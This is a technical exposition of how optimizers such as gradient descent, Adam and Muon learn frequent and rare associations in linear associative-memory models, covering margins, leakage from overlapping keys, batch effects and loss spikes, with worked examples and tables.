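### Recall, low loss and large margins

How long a model takes to learn a pair depends heavily on the threshold used. Suppose there are two possible answers, the pair has frequency 0.001, and η = 1. Starting from zero, the model recalls the pair after one step, but it takes about 11,000 steps to bring the loss on the pair below 0.05 and 11 million to reach a margin of 10.

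Recall comes before low loss because it needs only a positive margin, which the first full-batch step from zero gives every pair, however rare. A low loss needs a large margin, and saturation slows the margin's growth. Reaching a small loss ε on a pair takes time of about 1/(cε), and reaching a margin of m takes about e^m/c.

A very large learning rate would remove these differences. With η = 10,000, one step gives the same rare pair a margin of 10. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance* notes that a single, arbitrarily large step solves this kind of problem, so the setting is unsuitable for studying large steps. When keys overlap, such a step can erase other associations.

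Recall and loss constrain each other. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) sums the loss over N pairs with N different answers, without weighting by frequency. If the matrix recalls every pair, so that the smallest margin γ is positive, multiplying the matrix by a factor a makes the total loss at most N(N − 1)e^(−aγ), which approaches zero as a grows. If the matrix fails to recall even one pair, the total loss is at least log 2, because the correct answer to that pair has a probability of at most one half.

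Language models, however, train on an average loss weighted by frequency. A forgotten pair with frequency 0.001 can add as little as 0.001 × log 2, or 0.0007, to that average, so a model can reach a very low training loss and still fail on rare facts. A model can also recall every pair while its loss is high. With 50,000 answers and a margin of 3 on every pair, it answers everything correctly at a loss of 7.8.

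Scaling up the matrix enlarges every margin without changing any answers, so a margin indicates robustness only relative to the size of the matrix. The max-margin solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible relative to that size.

### What ends or alters the growth

When the data contain inconsistent answers, the best margin is finite. Li and colleagues analyse the case in which a share α of the labels are each replaced by a random draw from all M answers. The best margin is then log(1 + M(1 − α)/α). With 100 answers and a tenth of the labels random, this is 6.8, and training beyond it would make the model overconfident.

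Rounding in computer arithmetic also limits how far an association can strengthen. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113. Once the networks got every training example right, the gradient mostly pointed in a direction that scaled up the scores without changing any answers. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than 2^(−23) to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. So when the correct answer's score leads by about 16, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the gradient on that score becomes zero. The scores of wrong answers can still receive small updates, but Prieto and colleagues found that improvement on unseen examples stopped when this rounding set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic. In the two-answer model, a pair with frequency 0.1 would need about 44 million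 time units to reach a lead of 16.

Saturation also appears in more complex models. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified attention layer that must combine a subject and a relation to find an answer. When gradient flow trains the layer's two matrices together, the errors fall as 1/(t log t), only slightly faster than 1/t. Muon largely removes this slowdown.

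For full language models, the evidence supports slow growth but not the 1/t law. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed list of keys with random input vectors and train a single matrix to match a fixed "teacher" matrix. When the teacher's predictions are confident, the loss falls as t^(−1/3) over a long middle stretch of training. During that stretch, halving the loss takes eight times as many total steps, compared with twice as many under a 1/t law. The difference probably arises because some random inputs lie almost on the border between two answers. However large the matrix's weights grow, a few inputs remain close enough to the border to have a high loss, whereas a finite set of orthogonal keys has no such borderline cases.

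Liu and colleagues also found exponents close to 1/3 in checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Each fit subtracts an estimate of the loss that further training can't remove, and the exponent is sensitive to that estimate. Liu and colleagues suggest that an influential earlier exponent of 0.095 was so low because this irreducible loss was set to zero in the fit. The Pythia scores are more direct evidence, since their spread first grew at roughly the predicted rate, then levelled off while the loss continued to fall. Pythia was trained with substantial weight decay, which limits the size of the weights, so Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress mainly to changes in the weights' direction.

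## Why rare associations are learned late, and how the optimizer matters

With orthogonal keys, a pair that is a hundred times rarer than another takes a hundred times as long to reach the same margin. Natural text contains many rare pairs because its word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a 50,000-word vocabulary that followed this law exactly, each word outside the top 1,000 would make up less than 0.01% of the text, but together these words would make up about a third of it.

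Frequent pairs slow the learning of rare ones in two ways. They make up most of the training data, so a rare pair is missing from many batches and its own write is small. When keys overlap, the writes for frequent pairs also change the rare pair's scores, sometimes by more than the rare pair's own write does.

### Small writes and the limit on the learning rate

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text and grouped the tokens to be predicted by frequency, with each group covering about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch, made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all groups.

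They then reproduced the gap with images of handwritten digits. Half of the images came from the ten usual classes, with about 5,000 examples each. The other half came from about 10,000 new classes with five examples each, made by adding a small barcode to copies of existing images. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half. These runs used the full dataset at every step, so infrequent sampling of rare classes can't fully explain the delay, and the small size of each rare class's write to the weights is enough to cause it.

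A larger learning rate would enlarge every write, but the frequent pairs limit how large it can be. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of simple losses, p_k w_k²/2, one for each class k with frequency p_k. A gradient step multiplies w_k by 1 − ηp_k. If η exceeds 2/p_1, w_1 overshoots zero by more at each step, and the loss on the most frequent class grows. With η = 1/p_1 and frequencies proportional to 1/k, the first class reaches its minimum loss in one step, while the thousandth needs about 1,000 steps to shrink its error to 37% of its starting value.

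This limit does not apply to the one-matrix model with orthogonal keys and consistent answers, because its best margins are infinite and no step can overshoot them. It does apply when answers are inconsistent. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li and colleagues prove that when some labels are random, gradient descent is stable near the best matrix only if ηp_1 stays below a constant, so the most frequent pair limits the learning rate for all the others.

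Sign descent avoids the problem by keeping only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every entry of the matrix moves by exactly η. Adam without its running averages behaves similarly. If each token has its own coordinate, each step raises the correct answer's score and lowers each wrong answer's score by η for every input, so every margin grows by 2η per step, whatever the pair's frequency. The loss on each pair then falls exponentially, whereas under gradient flow it falls as 1/(p(x)t). In the experiments, sign descent performed about as well as Adam. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length also helped, but did much less to close the gap between frequent and rare classes.

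Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved SGD, which supports the explanation, although the reweighting changes what the model is trained to do. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

### Leakage from frequent pairs

With overlapping keys, a rare pair has a second problem, which shows up after a single step from W = 0. Number the pairs from most to least frequent, with keys e_i and values u_i, and let the frequency p_i be proportional to i^(−α) for some α above 1. All the vectors are random, so two of them typically overlap by about 1/√d. With very many possible answers, the average predicted value is close to zero at the start, and one full-batch step gives approximately

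W = η Σ_k p_k u_k e_k^T

Looking up input i then gives answer j the score

u_j^T W e_i = η Σ_k p_k (u_j^T u_k)(e_k^T e_i)

1. For the correct answer, j = i, the term with k = i dominates, because both inner products are close to 1. The score is about ηp_i.
2. For a wrong answer j that belongs to a frequent pair, the largest term is the one with k = j. The value matches exactly and the keys overlap by about 1/√d, so the score is about ηp_j/√d in size. The remaining terms are smaller.
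3. The model recalls pair i only if its signal, p_i, exceeds the leakage from the most frequent pairs, which is about p_1/√d.
4. Since p_i/p_1 = i^(−α), this requires i^(−α) > d^(−1/2), or i < d^(1/(2α)).

A single overlap is as likely to lower a wrong answer's score (if negative) as to raise it (if positive). Because several of the most frequent pairs interfere at once, at least one of them usually raises the score of a wrong answer.

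With d = 10,000 and α = 1.5, the limit is about 20 pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table compares signal with leakage for these values of d and α, with η = 1 and the frequencies scaled to sum to one.

| Rank of the pair | Signal p_i | Leakage from the top pair | Signal divided by leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0342 | 0.0038 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 0.0121 | 0.0038 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.0043 | 0.0038 | 1.1 |
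| 50 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0038 | 0.10 |

Changing the learning rate makes no difference, since it multiplies signal and leakage equally. Increasing the embedding dimension helps, but slowly. With α = 1.5, it must grow eightfold to double the number of recalled pairs. The remaining pairs are lost because the step writes pairs at such unequal strengths, not because the matrix lacks capacity. A matrix of this size can hold on the order of d², or 100 million, pairs, up to logarithmic factors.

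*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) proves that d^(1/(2α)) is correct up to logarithmic factors. The paper also adds a limit from sampling. A batch of B examples is unlikely to contain a pair much rarer than 1/B, so one step can reliably recall only about B^(1/α) pairs, and the smaller of the two limits applies. For gradient descent, the two limits are equal at a batch size of about √d, which is 100 in this example. Larger batches contain more rare pairs, but the leakage prevents the step from reliably recalling them.

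### Equalising the singular values

Muon is an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024. Recent large models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 were trained with variants of it (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*).

Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products s_k a_k b_k^T, where the vectors a_k are orthonormal and so are the vectors b_k. The non-negative weights s_k are the matrix's singular values. Muon takes the momentum average of the gradient and uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication to replace each nonzero singular value with roughly 1.

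Suppose the keys e_i and values u_i are orthonormal and there are thousands of possible answers. The first gradient is then almost exactly a sum of terms p_i u_i e_i^T, where p_i is the frequency of pair i, so its singular values are approximately the frequencies. A gradient step therefore stores each pair with a strength proportional to its frequency, whereas a Muon step stores all pairs with the same strength.

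Li and colleagues follow this over many steps for K pairs that fall into groups of equal frequency. With a learning rate of 1 and no label noise, every pair's loss falls roughly as K e^(−t) under Muon, whatever its frequency. Comparing Muon with gradient descent at the same learning rate favors Muon, because Muon's steps are much larger, so Li and colleagues also ran gradient descent with its steps rescaled to a fixed length. This version learned faster than ordinary gradient descent, but still more slowly than Muon and less evenly across frequencies.

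Label noise makes the comparison fairer because it limits the learning rate of gradient descent. If the number of groups stays fixed, Muon gets close to the best possible loss in roughly C times fewer steps than gradient descent, where C is the number of pairs in each group. Its fixed-size steps then keep overshooting the finite target, so the loss fluctuates by order η², where η is the learning rate. Lowering η is necessary for the last part of the improvement.

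With random keys and many more pairs than dimensions, the singular values no longer correspond to individual pairs, but equalising them still helps. Kim and colleagues show that a large share of the gradient's singular values are at most about d^(−α), roughly the frequency of the d-th pair. Muon magnifies these directions by a factor of about d^α, and a rare pair's random vectors lie mostly along them. The signal for pair i therefore rises from p_i to about p_i d^α. A frequent pair gains little, because its strength can't exceed about 1, and it still leaks about 1/√d into other pairs' scores. Recall now requires

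i^(−α) d^α > d^(−1/2), or i < d^(1 + 1/(2α))

This is d times as many pairs as gradient descent recalls. For d = 10,000 and α = 1.5, the count rises from about 20 to about 215,000.

These counts leave out logarithmic factors, which matter at this size. The proof for Muon divides the count by (log d)^(2 + 5/α), which is about 140,000 here and would more than cancel the gain. Simulations with 100,000 pairs give better evidence at practical sizes. In them, the number of pairs recalled after one step grew with d at close to the predicted rates for both optimizers.

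Muon needs large batches to reach its limit. Its critical batch size, beyond which more examples don't help, is about d^(α + 1/2), or 100 million in the example, compared with 100 for gradient descent. With fewer than 100 examples per batch, models trained with either optimizer recall about the same number of pairs, since neither optimizer can store a pair that hasn't appeared in the examples.

In this model, one Muon step matches a step of Newton's method, which uses second derivatives of the loss and takes far more computation. That result depends on embeddings being spread evenly over all directions. Unlike Newton's method, Muon recalls fewer pairs as the embeddings become more uneven.

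*Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (Kim, Ozkara and Park, 2026) analyzes an extreme case in which the coordinates of the answer embeddings shrink as a power of their position and there are many more pairs than key dimensions. As the dimensions grow, the share of all pairs recalled after one step tends to 0 for both gradient descent and Muon. The share tends to 1 if every row of the gradient is rescaled to the same length before Muon is applied. Muon corrects unequal frequencies, but the unequal answer coordinates are a second source of imbalance here. Trained embeddings also tend to concentrate in a fraction of their dimensions, so results for evenly spread embeddings probably overstate what Muon alone can do.

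### How long the advantage lasts

Leakage delays the learning of rare pairs but doesn't prevent it. Once the model assigns high probability to the correct outputs for the most frequent pairs, saturation shrinks their writes, so they interfere less with the next most frequent pairs.

To calculate the later steps, Kim and colleagues simplify the gradient. They remove every pair that the model already recalls and treat all the others as if the model had learned nothing about them. With this thresholded gradient and unlimited batches, the predicted number of recalled pairs for d = 10,000 and α = 1.5, again without constants and logarithms, is:

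| Step | Gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 215,000 |
| 2 | 460 | 1.7 million |
| 3 | 10,000 | 6.5 million |
| 4 | 215,000 | 16 million |
| 5 | 1.7 million | 30 million |
| 6 | 6.5 million | 45 million |

Gradient descent needs three steps to recall d pairs, and Muon passes that number in one. After that, both follow the same rule, so gradient descent stays three steps behind. Muon recalls ten thousand times as many pairs as gradient descent after the first step, but only about seven times as many after the sixth, as both approach d² pairs.

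This assumes that gradient descent uses the best possible learning rates, which rise steeply. In this example, the rate for the fourth step is about a million times the rate for the first. Kim and colleagues found such a schedule numerically unstable, especially for large α, so the gap may last longer in practice than in the table.

Exact gradients don't have a sharp threshold, since many pairs are partly learned at any time. Kim and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their result holds for exact gradients, and their simulations support this. Muon's capacity grew about as predicted over the first four steps, though the fit was looser at small α and later steps.

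Kim and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. When all tokens were equally common, Muon and AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) performed about equally well. As the frequencies became more unequal, AdamW's performance dropped much more than Muon's. Muon also reached near-perfect accuracy at a smaller batch size than the other optimizers, which goes against the one-step analysis, where Muon has a much larger critical batch size. They attribute this to differences in the task and the optimizer settings.

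### Rare facts in language models

If Muon helps because it writes associations more evenly, it should help most in the matrices that store them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, using a language model with 160 million parameters. They trained some of its matrices with Muon and the rest with Adam, and compared the loss on unseen web text after 10,000 steps.

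| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.565 |

Using Muon on the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave 94% of the full improvement. Using it only on the value and output matrices gave 45%, while using it only on the query and key matrices, which have as many parameters, gave 9%. A version of the model with a different type of feed-forward layer showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that Muon improves the storage of facts, but overall loss doesn't show which facts the model stores better.

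In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model of the same size to answer questions about the birthdays, employers and other details of more than 200,000 invented people. Some people appeared in the training data far more often than others, following a power law. SGD, Adam and Muon all learned the people who appeared most often quickly and almost perfectly. For the rarest people, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did substantially better than Adam. Using Muon only on the value, output and feed-forward matrices produced most of the gain for rare people, while using it only on the query and key matrices produced little.

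The paper also analyses one step from zero weights for K orthonormal pairs in two frequency groups. Suppose K = 1,000 and a fifth of the pairs make up four-fifths of the data, so each frequent pair is 16 times as common as each rare one. A gradient descent step large enough to give the frequent pairs' correct answers a probability of 0.9 gives the rare pairs' correct answers a probability of only about 0.002. With Muon, the two probabilities become almost equal as K grows.

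### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Sign descent, like Muon, treats all pairs equally when every token has its own coordinate. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kunstner and Bach that sign descent beats gradient descent on a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. But in a real network, each embedding is spread over many coordinates, and taking signs can mix up different pairs, so Adam, which behaves much like sign descent, may not match Muon.

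Chen and colleagues give an example with two pairs. The frequent pair's key is (0.41, −0.91) and the rare pair's key is (0.91, 0.41). These keys are orthogonal, so a gradient step for the frequent pair doesn't affect the rare pair. Sign descent replaces the frequent pair's key with (1, −1) in the update, which has an inner product of 0.5 with the rare pair's key. Each update for the frequent pair therefore also raises the score of the frequent pair's answer on the rare input. When they simulated this with one example per batch and a rare pair that made up 5% of the data, sign descent steadily lowered the rare pair's margin, while Muon slowly raised it.

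Wang and colleagues prove that sign descent can learn the same set of pairs evenly with one choice of orthonormal embeddings and very unevenly with another. Muon avoids this dependence on the embeddings because rotating the coordinates of the gradient rotates its update in the same way.

Li and colleagues tested an idealised sign descent that works in coordinates aligned with the pairs. On 100 pairs in ten frequency groups, with a tenth of the labels random, its loss followed almost the same path as Muon's with twice the learning rate. Ordinary sign descent failed to learn the rare groups. Nobody knows the right coordinates in a real network, so the idealised version isn't a practical optimizer. But it shows that the sign operation works well in the right coordinates, and Muon finds suitable ones from the gradient.

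### Batches that miss the rare pair

Most of these results use full-batch gradients, while real training uses random batches. Muon may be more sensitive to this difference, because it magnifies weak directions of the gradient whether they carry signal or noise. Chen and colleagues first consider a gradient that is much weaker than the random noise around it, where the noise is equally strong in all directions. Muon's average update is then the true gradient multiplied by a constant, so Muon has no advantage over SGD on rare pairs.

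When each batch contains only a sample of the associations, a pair missing from the batch contributes nothing to the gradient, so Muon without momentum stores nothing for it in that step. The batch size therefore determines how far Muon can even out learning between common and rare associations.

The case of two pairs and two answers has an exact solution. The gradient has a single nonzero singular value, so both pairs must share one update of fixed size. If the frequent pair is far ahead, its own gradient has saturated, and any batch that contains the rare pair mostly strengthens the rare pair. The frequent pair then advances only in batches that contain nothing else. The probability of such a batch is (1 − p)^B, where p is the rare pair's frequency. If this is below one half, the rare pair catches up, which requires a batch size above

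B = log 2 / (−log(1 − p))

The threshold is about 0.69/p examples for a rare pair with frequency p, or 69 examples at a frequency of 0.01 and 693 at 0.001. Below the threshold, both margins grow in proportion to time but at different rates, so the gap between them widens.

With more pairs, the speed at which a pair is learned depends mainly on Bp, the expected number of times it appears in a batch. In simulations, the growth rate of a pair's margin roughly followed 1 − e^(−Bp), the chance that a batch contains the pair. With 1,000 examples per batch, a pair with frequency 0.01 grows at almost full speed, while one with frequency 0.0001 grows at about a tenth of that speed. Muon can therefore learn moderately rare pairs about as fast as common ones, but it still learns the rarest pairs much more slowly.

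When labels are noisy, even a frequent pair's gradient is mostly noise near the best possible margin, because the true gradient is close to zero there but the random labels still vary. In this regime, Chen and colleagues predict that Muon corrects errors on a pair at a rate proportional to √p, where p is the pair's frequency, while SGD's rate is proportional to p. Errors on a pair that is a hundred times rarer would then take ten times as long to correct with Muon and a hundred times as long with SGD. The derivation relies on approximations, but a simulation of the complete model gave an exponent of 0.494, close to the predicted 0.5.

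Momentum partly makes up for small batches by averaging gradients over several of them. With a decay factor of 0.9, the average has as little sampling noise in its frequencies as a batch 19 times as large. But a long average also contains out-of-date gradients. Chen and colleagues suggest longer averages for rare pairs, whose gradients change slowly, and shorter ones for frequent pairs. They tried an existing method along these lines on a language model with 120 million parameters. After 30,000 steps, the validation loss was 2.989, compared with 3.010 for ordinary Muon. They ran each method only once and didn't measure rare facts separately.

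### When learning evenly does harm

Learning frequent patterns first can sometimes help. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that it can work as a curriculum, in which the model finds a simple shared structure before it can memorise separate cases. In their experiments on three small tasks, Muon lost this benefit.

In one experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits, but every training image also contained a single pixel whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was dim, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer, while Muon picked up the pixel earlier, so SGD was more accurate on images without the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, the result reversed, because the pixel was now the stronger cue and SGD learned it first. Which optimizer is safer against misleading cues therefore depends on whether the useful cue or the misleading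 one is stronger in the data.

Another task used the same mapping of four items in seven input formats and seven output formats. Training covered 14 of the 49 format combinations. SGD learned the shared mapping and got the unseen combinations right. A simplified Muon, without momentum, fitted the training data equally well but failed on most of the unseen combinations. SGD's hidden matrix had about four significant singular values, one for each dimension of the mapping. Muon's had many more, which suggests that Muon stored the combinations separately.

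The third task used the full Muon and a two-layer transformer. The model had to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. It was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested on steps of −2. The model trained with SGD handled the new step almost as well as a step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly on it.

These results don't contradict the gains on rare facts, because the tasks benefit from different kinds of learning. Knowing the capital of France doesn't help a model infer the capital of Kenya, so it can store the two facts separately without doing worse. But counting backwards in twos follows from a rule that the other sequences share. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li and colleagues find that Muon learns subjects and relations at about the same speed. They draw a similar distinction between their own test, which uses facts from the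 training distribution, and those of Dragutinović and colleagues, which use combinations or conditions left out of training.

Language models need both kinds of learning, and it is unclear how Muon's benefits and harms balance at scale. Dragutinović and colleagues used only small models, and they point out that plain SGD is too unstable to train large ones, which rules out a direct comparison. On the counting task, changing the order of the training data didn't help Muon, but making the weights learn in a set order helped. The harm may come from learning everything at once, and a training schedule might reduce it while keeping Muon's advantage on rare facts.

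## Correlated keys, oscillations and loss spikes

When keys and values are orthogonal and answers are consistent, every margin rises at every full-batch step, and a larger learning rate only makes it rise faster. When keys overlap, writing one association can lower another's margin. If the learning rate is large, the margins may then oscillate for many steps, and the loss can rise well above its starting value before it settles.

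### Scores as interacting particles

To see how scores affect one another, multiply the gradient descent update by u_y^T on the left and e_x on the right. This gives the change in the score of answer y for input x:

change in score = η Σ_x′ p(x′) (e_x′^T e_x) u_y^T (u_correct − ū_x′)

The sum runs over all inputs x′, including x itself, and u_correct is the value of the correct answer to x′. The first inner product is the key overlap between x′ and x. The second measures how far the error vector for x′ points towards the value of y. Cabannes and colleagues prove this as their first theorem and call each score a particle, because the scores affect one another's movement like particles in a physical system.

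Everything on the right-hand side is either fixed (the frequencies and the overlaps) or a function of the current scores (the probabilities inside ū_x′). One could therefore simulate all of training from a table of overlaps, without storing W or the embeddings. The same is true of training on random batches.

Key overlaps couple the scores of different inputs, while value overlaps couple the scores of different answers. Value overlaps do little harm on their own. With two answers and orthogonal keys, they only change the squared distance between the values, |u_1 − u_2|². If the values have length one and an inner product of 0.9, the squared distance is 0.2, compared with 2 for orthogonal values. The margins therefore grow ten times more slowly at first, but they never fall.

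### Two tokens with overlapping keys

The simplest case with interference has two inputs and two answers, where answer 1 is correct for input 1 and answer 2 for input 2. Both keys have length one, and α now stands for the overlap between them. The margins are

m_1 = (u_1 − u_2)^T W e_1 and m_2 = (u_2 − u_1)^T W e_2

With two answers, the write for input 1 is η p_1 (u_1 − u_2) e_1^T / (1 + e^(m_1)). It raises m_1 by η c p_1 / (1 + e^(m_1)), where c = |u_1 − u_2|² (the frequency is now written separately). In m_2, the values appear in the opposite order and the keys match only to the extent α, so the same write changes m_2 by −α times that amount. Adding the write for input 2 gives, for i = 1, 2 and with j as the other input:

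Δm_i = cη [ p_i / (1 + e^(m_i)) − α p_j / (1 + e^(m_j)) ]

If α is zero, the two orthogonal pairs grow separately. If α is negative, both terms are positive, and each write also strengthens the other association. The write for input 1 pushes vectors along e_1 towards answer 1 and away from answer 2. Input 2's key points partly in the opposite direction, so the same write pushes it towards answer 2, its correct answer. With p = (0.75, 0.25), c = 2, η = 10 and α = −0.5, the first step from W = 0 raises the rarer token's margin to 6.25, compared with 2.5 for orthogonal keys.

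A large vocabulary can't rely on this effect, because the average overlap among N unit vectors is at least −1/(N − 1), which is close to zero when N is large. When α is positive, the two tokens compete because their correct answers differ, so each write moves the other input towards the wrong answer. If both inputs had the same correct answer, a positive overlap would help both.

### A worked run

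Cabannes and colleagues plot the case p = (0.75, 0.25) and α = 0.95, which represents two tokens with very similar keys, one of them three times as common as the other. With c = 2 and W = 0 at the start, the equation gives the following margins and losses for learning rates of 10 and 1:

| Step | m_1 (η = 10) | m_2 (η = 10) | Loss (η = 10) | m_1 (η = 1) | m_2 (η = 1) | Loss (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
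| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 5.13 | −4.63 | 1.16 | 0.51 | −0.46 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.78 | −0.69 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 4.05 | −2.91 | 0.75 | 0.94 | −0.80 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 1.59 | 0.64 | 1.03 | −0.86 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 7.24 | −5.39 | 1.35 | 1.09 | −0.88 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 2.52 | −0.42 | 0.29 | 1.13 | −0.89 | 0.52 |
| 15 | 1.72 | 2.33 | 0.15 | 1.27 | −0.71 | 0.46 |

With η = 10, the first step mostly stores the common token's association. Because the keys are nearly parallel, the matrix then gives answer 1 for both inputs with high confidence. This is correct for the common token, so its gradient is now close to zero, but wrong for the rare token, whose gradient is nearly as large as it can be. The second step therefore mostly stores the rare token's association and undoes most of the first step.

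After two steps the model recalls both associations, but the common token again has the larger gradient, so the third step raises m_1 and pushes m_2 back below zero. At step 4 the correction overshoots so far that the model gets the common token wrong. The loss is still lower than at step 3, when the model got only the rare token wrong, because m_1 is only slightly below zero. The swings don't shrink steadily, and the loss is highest at step 5. It rises for the last time at step 14, and both margins are positive from step 15 onwards.

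Associations can interfere even when the loss falls smoothly. With η = 1, the loss falls at every step, but the rare token's margin falls for six steps because the common token's write outweighs its own. The margin then recovers slowly and becomes positive only after about 50 steps. Until then, the model gets the rare association wrong, whereas the run with the spikes learns it in a third of the time.

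### How large the first spike can be

The first step from W = 0 has a simple lower bound on its loss. Both denominators are 2 at the start, so with c = 2 the rare token's margin after one step is m_2 = η(p_2 − αp_1). This is negative if αp_1 is greater than p_2. The loss averages over both tokens and neither term is negative, so the rare token's share alone gives

L(W_1) ≥ p_2 log(1 + e^(−m_2)) ≥ −p_2 m_2 = η (αp_1 − p_2) p_2

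The second inequality holds because log(1 + e^z) is always greater than z. In the worked run, the lower bound is 1.156 and the actual loss is 1.163. Cabannes and colleagues state the result as a proposition about loss spikes, which are rises in the training loss that later training undoes. Since the bound is proportional to η, increasing η can make the loss after a single step arbitrarily large.

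When αp_1 is greater than p_2, the first step leaves the rare token with the wrong answer, but that isn't enough to raise the average loss. The bound guarantees a rise above the initial 0.69 only if η is greater than about 6 in this example, and these frequencies are close to the worst possible for α = 0.95. The largest value of the bound over all frequencies is ηα²/(4(1 + α)). At an overlap of 0.2, this exceeds 0.69 only for learning rates above about 83. At 0.03, the typical overlap of random vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the learning rate would have to be over 3,000. Two unrelated tokens alone are therefore very unlikely to cause a visible spike, which requires closely related keys or many smaller overlaps whose effects add up.

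### Why the swings fade

The sum and the difference of the two margins behave very differently. Write g_i for p_i / (1 + e^(m_i)), the strength of the write for token i. Then

Δ(m_1 + m_2) = cη (1 − α)(g_1 + g_2)

Δ(m_1 − m_2) = cη (1 + α)(g_1 − g_2)

The sum rises at every step, even when the individual margins swing widely. In the run with η = 10, it grows from 0.5 after the first step to about 4.0 after the fifteenth. Each step also pushes the difference towards its balance point, where g_1 = g_2. With α = 0.95, 1 + α is 39 times as large as 1 − α, so training corrects the difference far more strongly than it raises the sum, and early in training it overcorrects.

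As the sum grows, both writes become weak near the point of balance. A given error in the difference then causes a smaller and smaller correction, which eventually becomes too small to overshoot. In the long run, the sum grows logarithmically while the difference settles at a constant.

Stability also depends on the shape of the loss. Because g_i can't exceed p_i, a confidently wrong answer produces only a limited correction. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that when there are two answers and the model can fit the data perfectly, gradient descent reduces this loss to zero at any constant learning rate, under mild conditions on the data. They also showed that training with the exponential loss, e^(−m), can diverge at large learning rates. The two losses are almost the same at large positive margins, but the gradient of the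 exponential loss grows without limit at negative ones, so each correction can be larger than the error that caused it.

### Sharpness and the stability threshold

A general way to tell whether a step will overshoot is from the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most steeply.

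Suppose the loss along one direction near a minimum is a quadratic with curvature λ. Each gradient step with learning rate η then multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, as with the quadratic losses of Kunstner and colleagues. The distance shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which means λ < 2/η. If ηλ is 1.9, each step lands on the other side of the minimum at 0.9 times the previous distance, so the oscillation dies out. If ηλ is 2.1, the distance grows by 10% per step. The sharpest direction crosses this limit first, so gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the sharpness there is below 2/η.

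For the two-token model, the sharpness is highest at W = 0, where it is 0.49 in the worked example. With η = 1, the threshold is 2, so the loss has to fall at every step. With η = 10, the threshold is 0.2, and training starts well above it. The sharpness falls as the margins grow, and it exceeds 0.2 for the last time at step 15, one step after the last rise in the loss. In this example, any learning rate below about 4 avoids spikes.

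Whether oscillations end depends on whether the loss has a finite minimum. If some matrix recalls every pair, the data are separable, and the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. The sharpness then approaches zero, so for any fixed η it eventually drops below 2/η and the oscillations end.

If the data are not separable, because some answers are inconsistent or there are too many pairs for the matrix, the minimum can be finite, and its sharpness H* is then a fixed positive number. For example, a single input might have two answers, one of which is correct 90% of the time. With c = 2, the margin changes by 2η(0.9 − p) at each step, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. The best margin is log 9, or about 2.2, and the sharpness there is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the largest stable learning rate is 2/0.18, or about 11. With η = 5, each step near the minimum cuts the remaining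 error to a tenth. With η = 20, the margin starts at 0, jumps to 16, falls to 12, 8, 4.0 and 0.7, then jumps back to 9.8 and never settles.

Cabannes and colleagues describe the same two outcomes but reverse an inequality. They write that training converges when H* is greater than 2/η and oscillates when η is greater than 2/H*, but these conditions are identical. Convergence needs H* to be less than 2/η, as the derivation shows.

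This condition applies only near the minimum. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) found that training can also cycle at learning rates below the threshold if it starts far enough from the minimum. A follow-up, *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025), attributes such cycles to a few very large examples that affect the gradient only in some regions of weight space.

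### How long the unstable phase lasts

Cabannes and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a small learning rate slows progress and a large one prolongs oscillation. They counted the steps needed to recall both tokens for learning rates from about 0.1 to 10. Greater overlap and more unequal frequencies both increased this number. Larger learning rates usually reduced it, although the very largest increased it when the frequencies were closer to equal.

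Extending the worked example to η = 100 shows that a larger spike need not mean a longer delay:

| Learning rate | Highest loss | Both tokens recalled from step | Loss after 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 (at the start) | about 50 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 15 | 0.15 |
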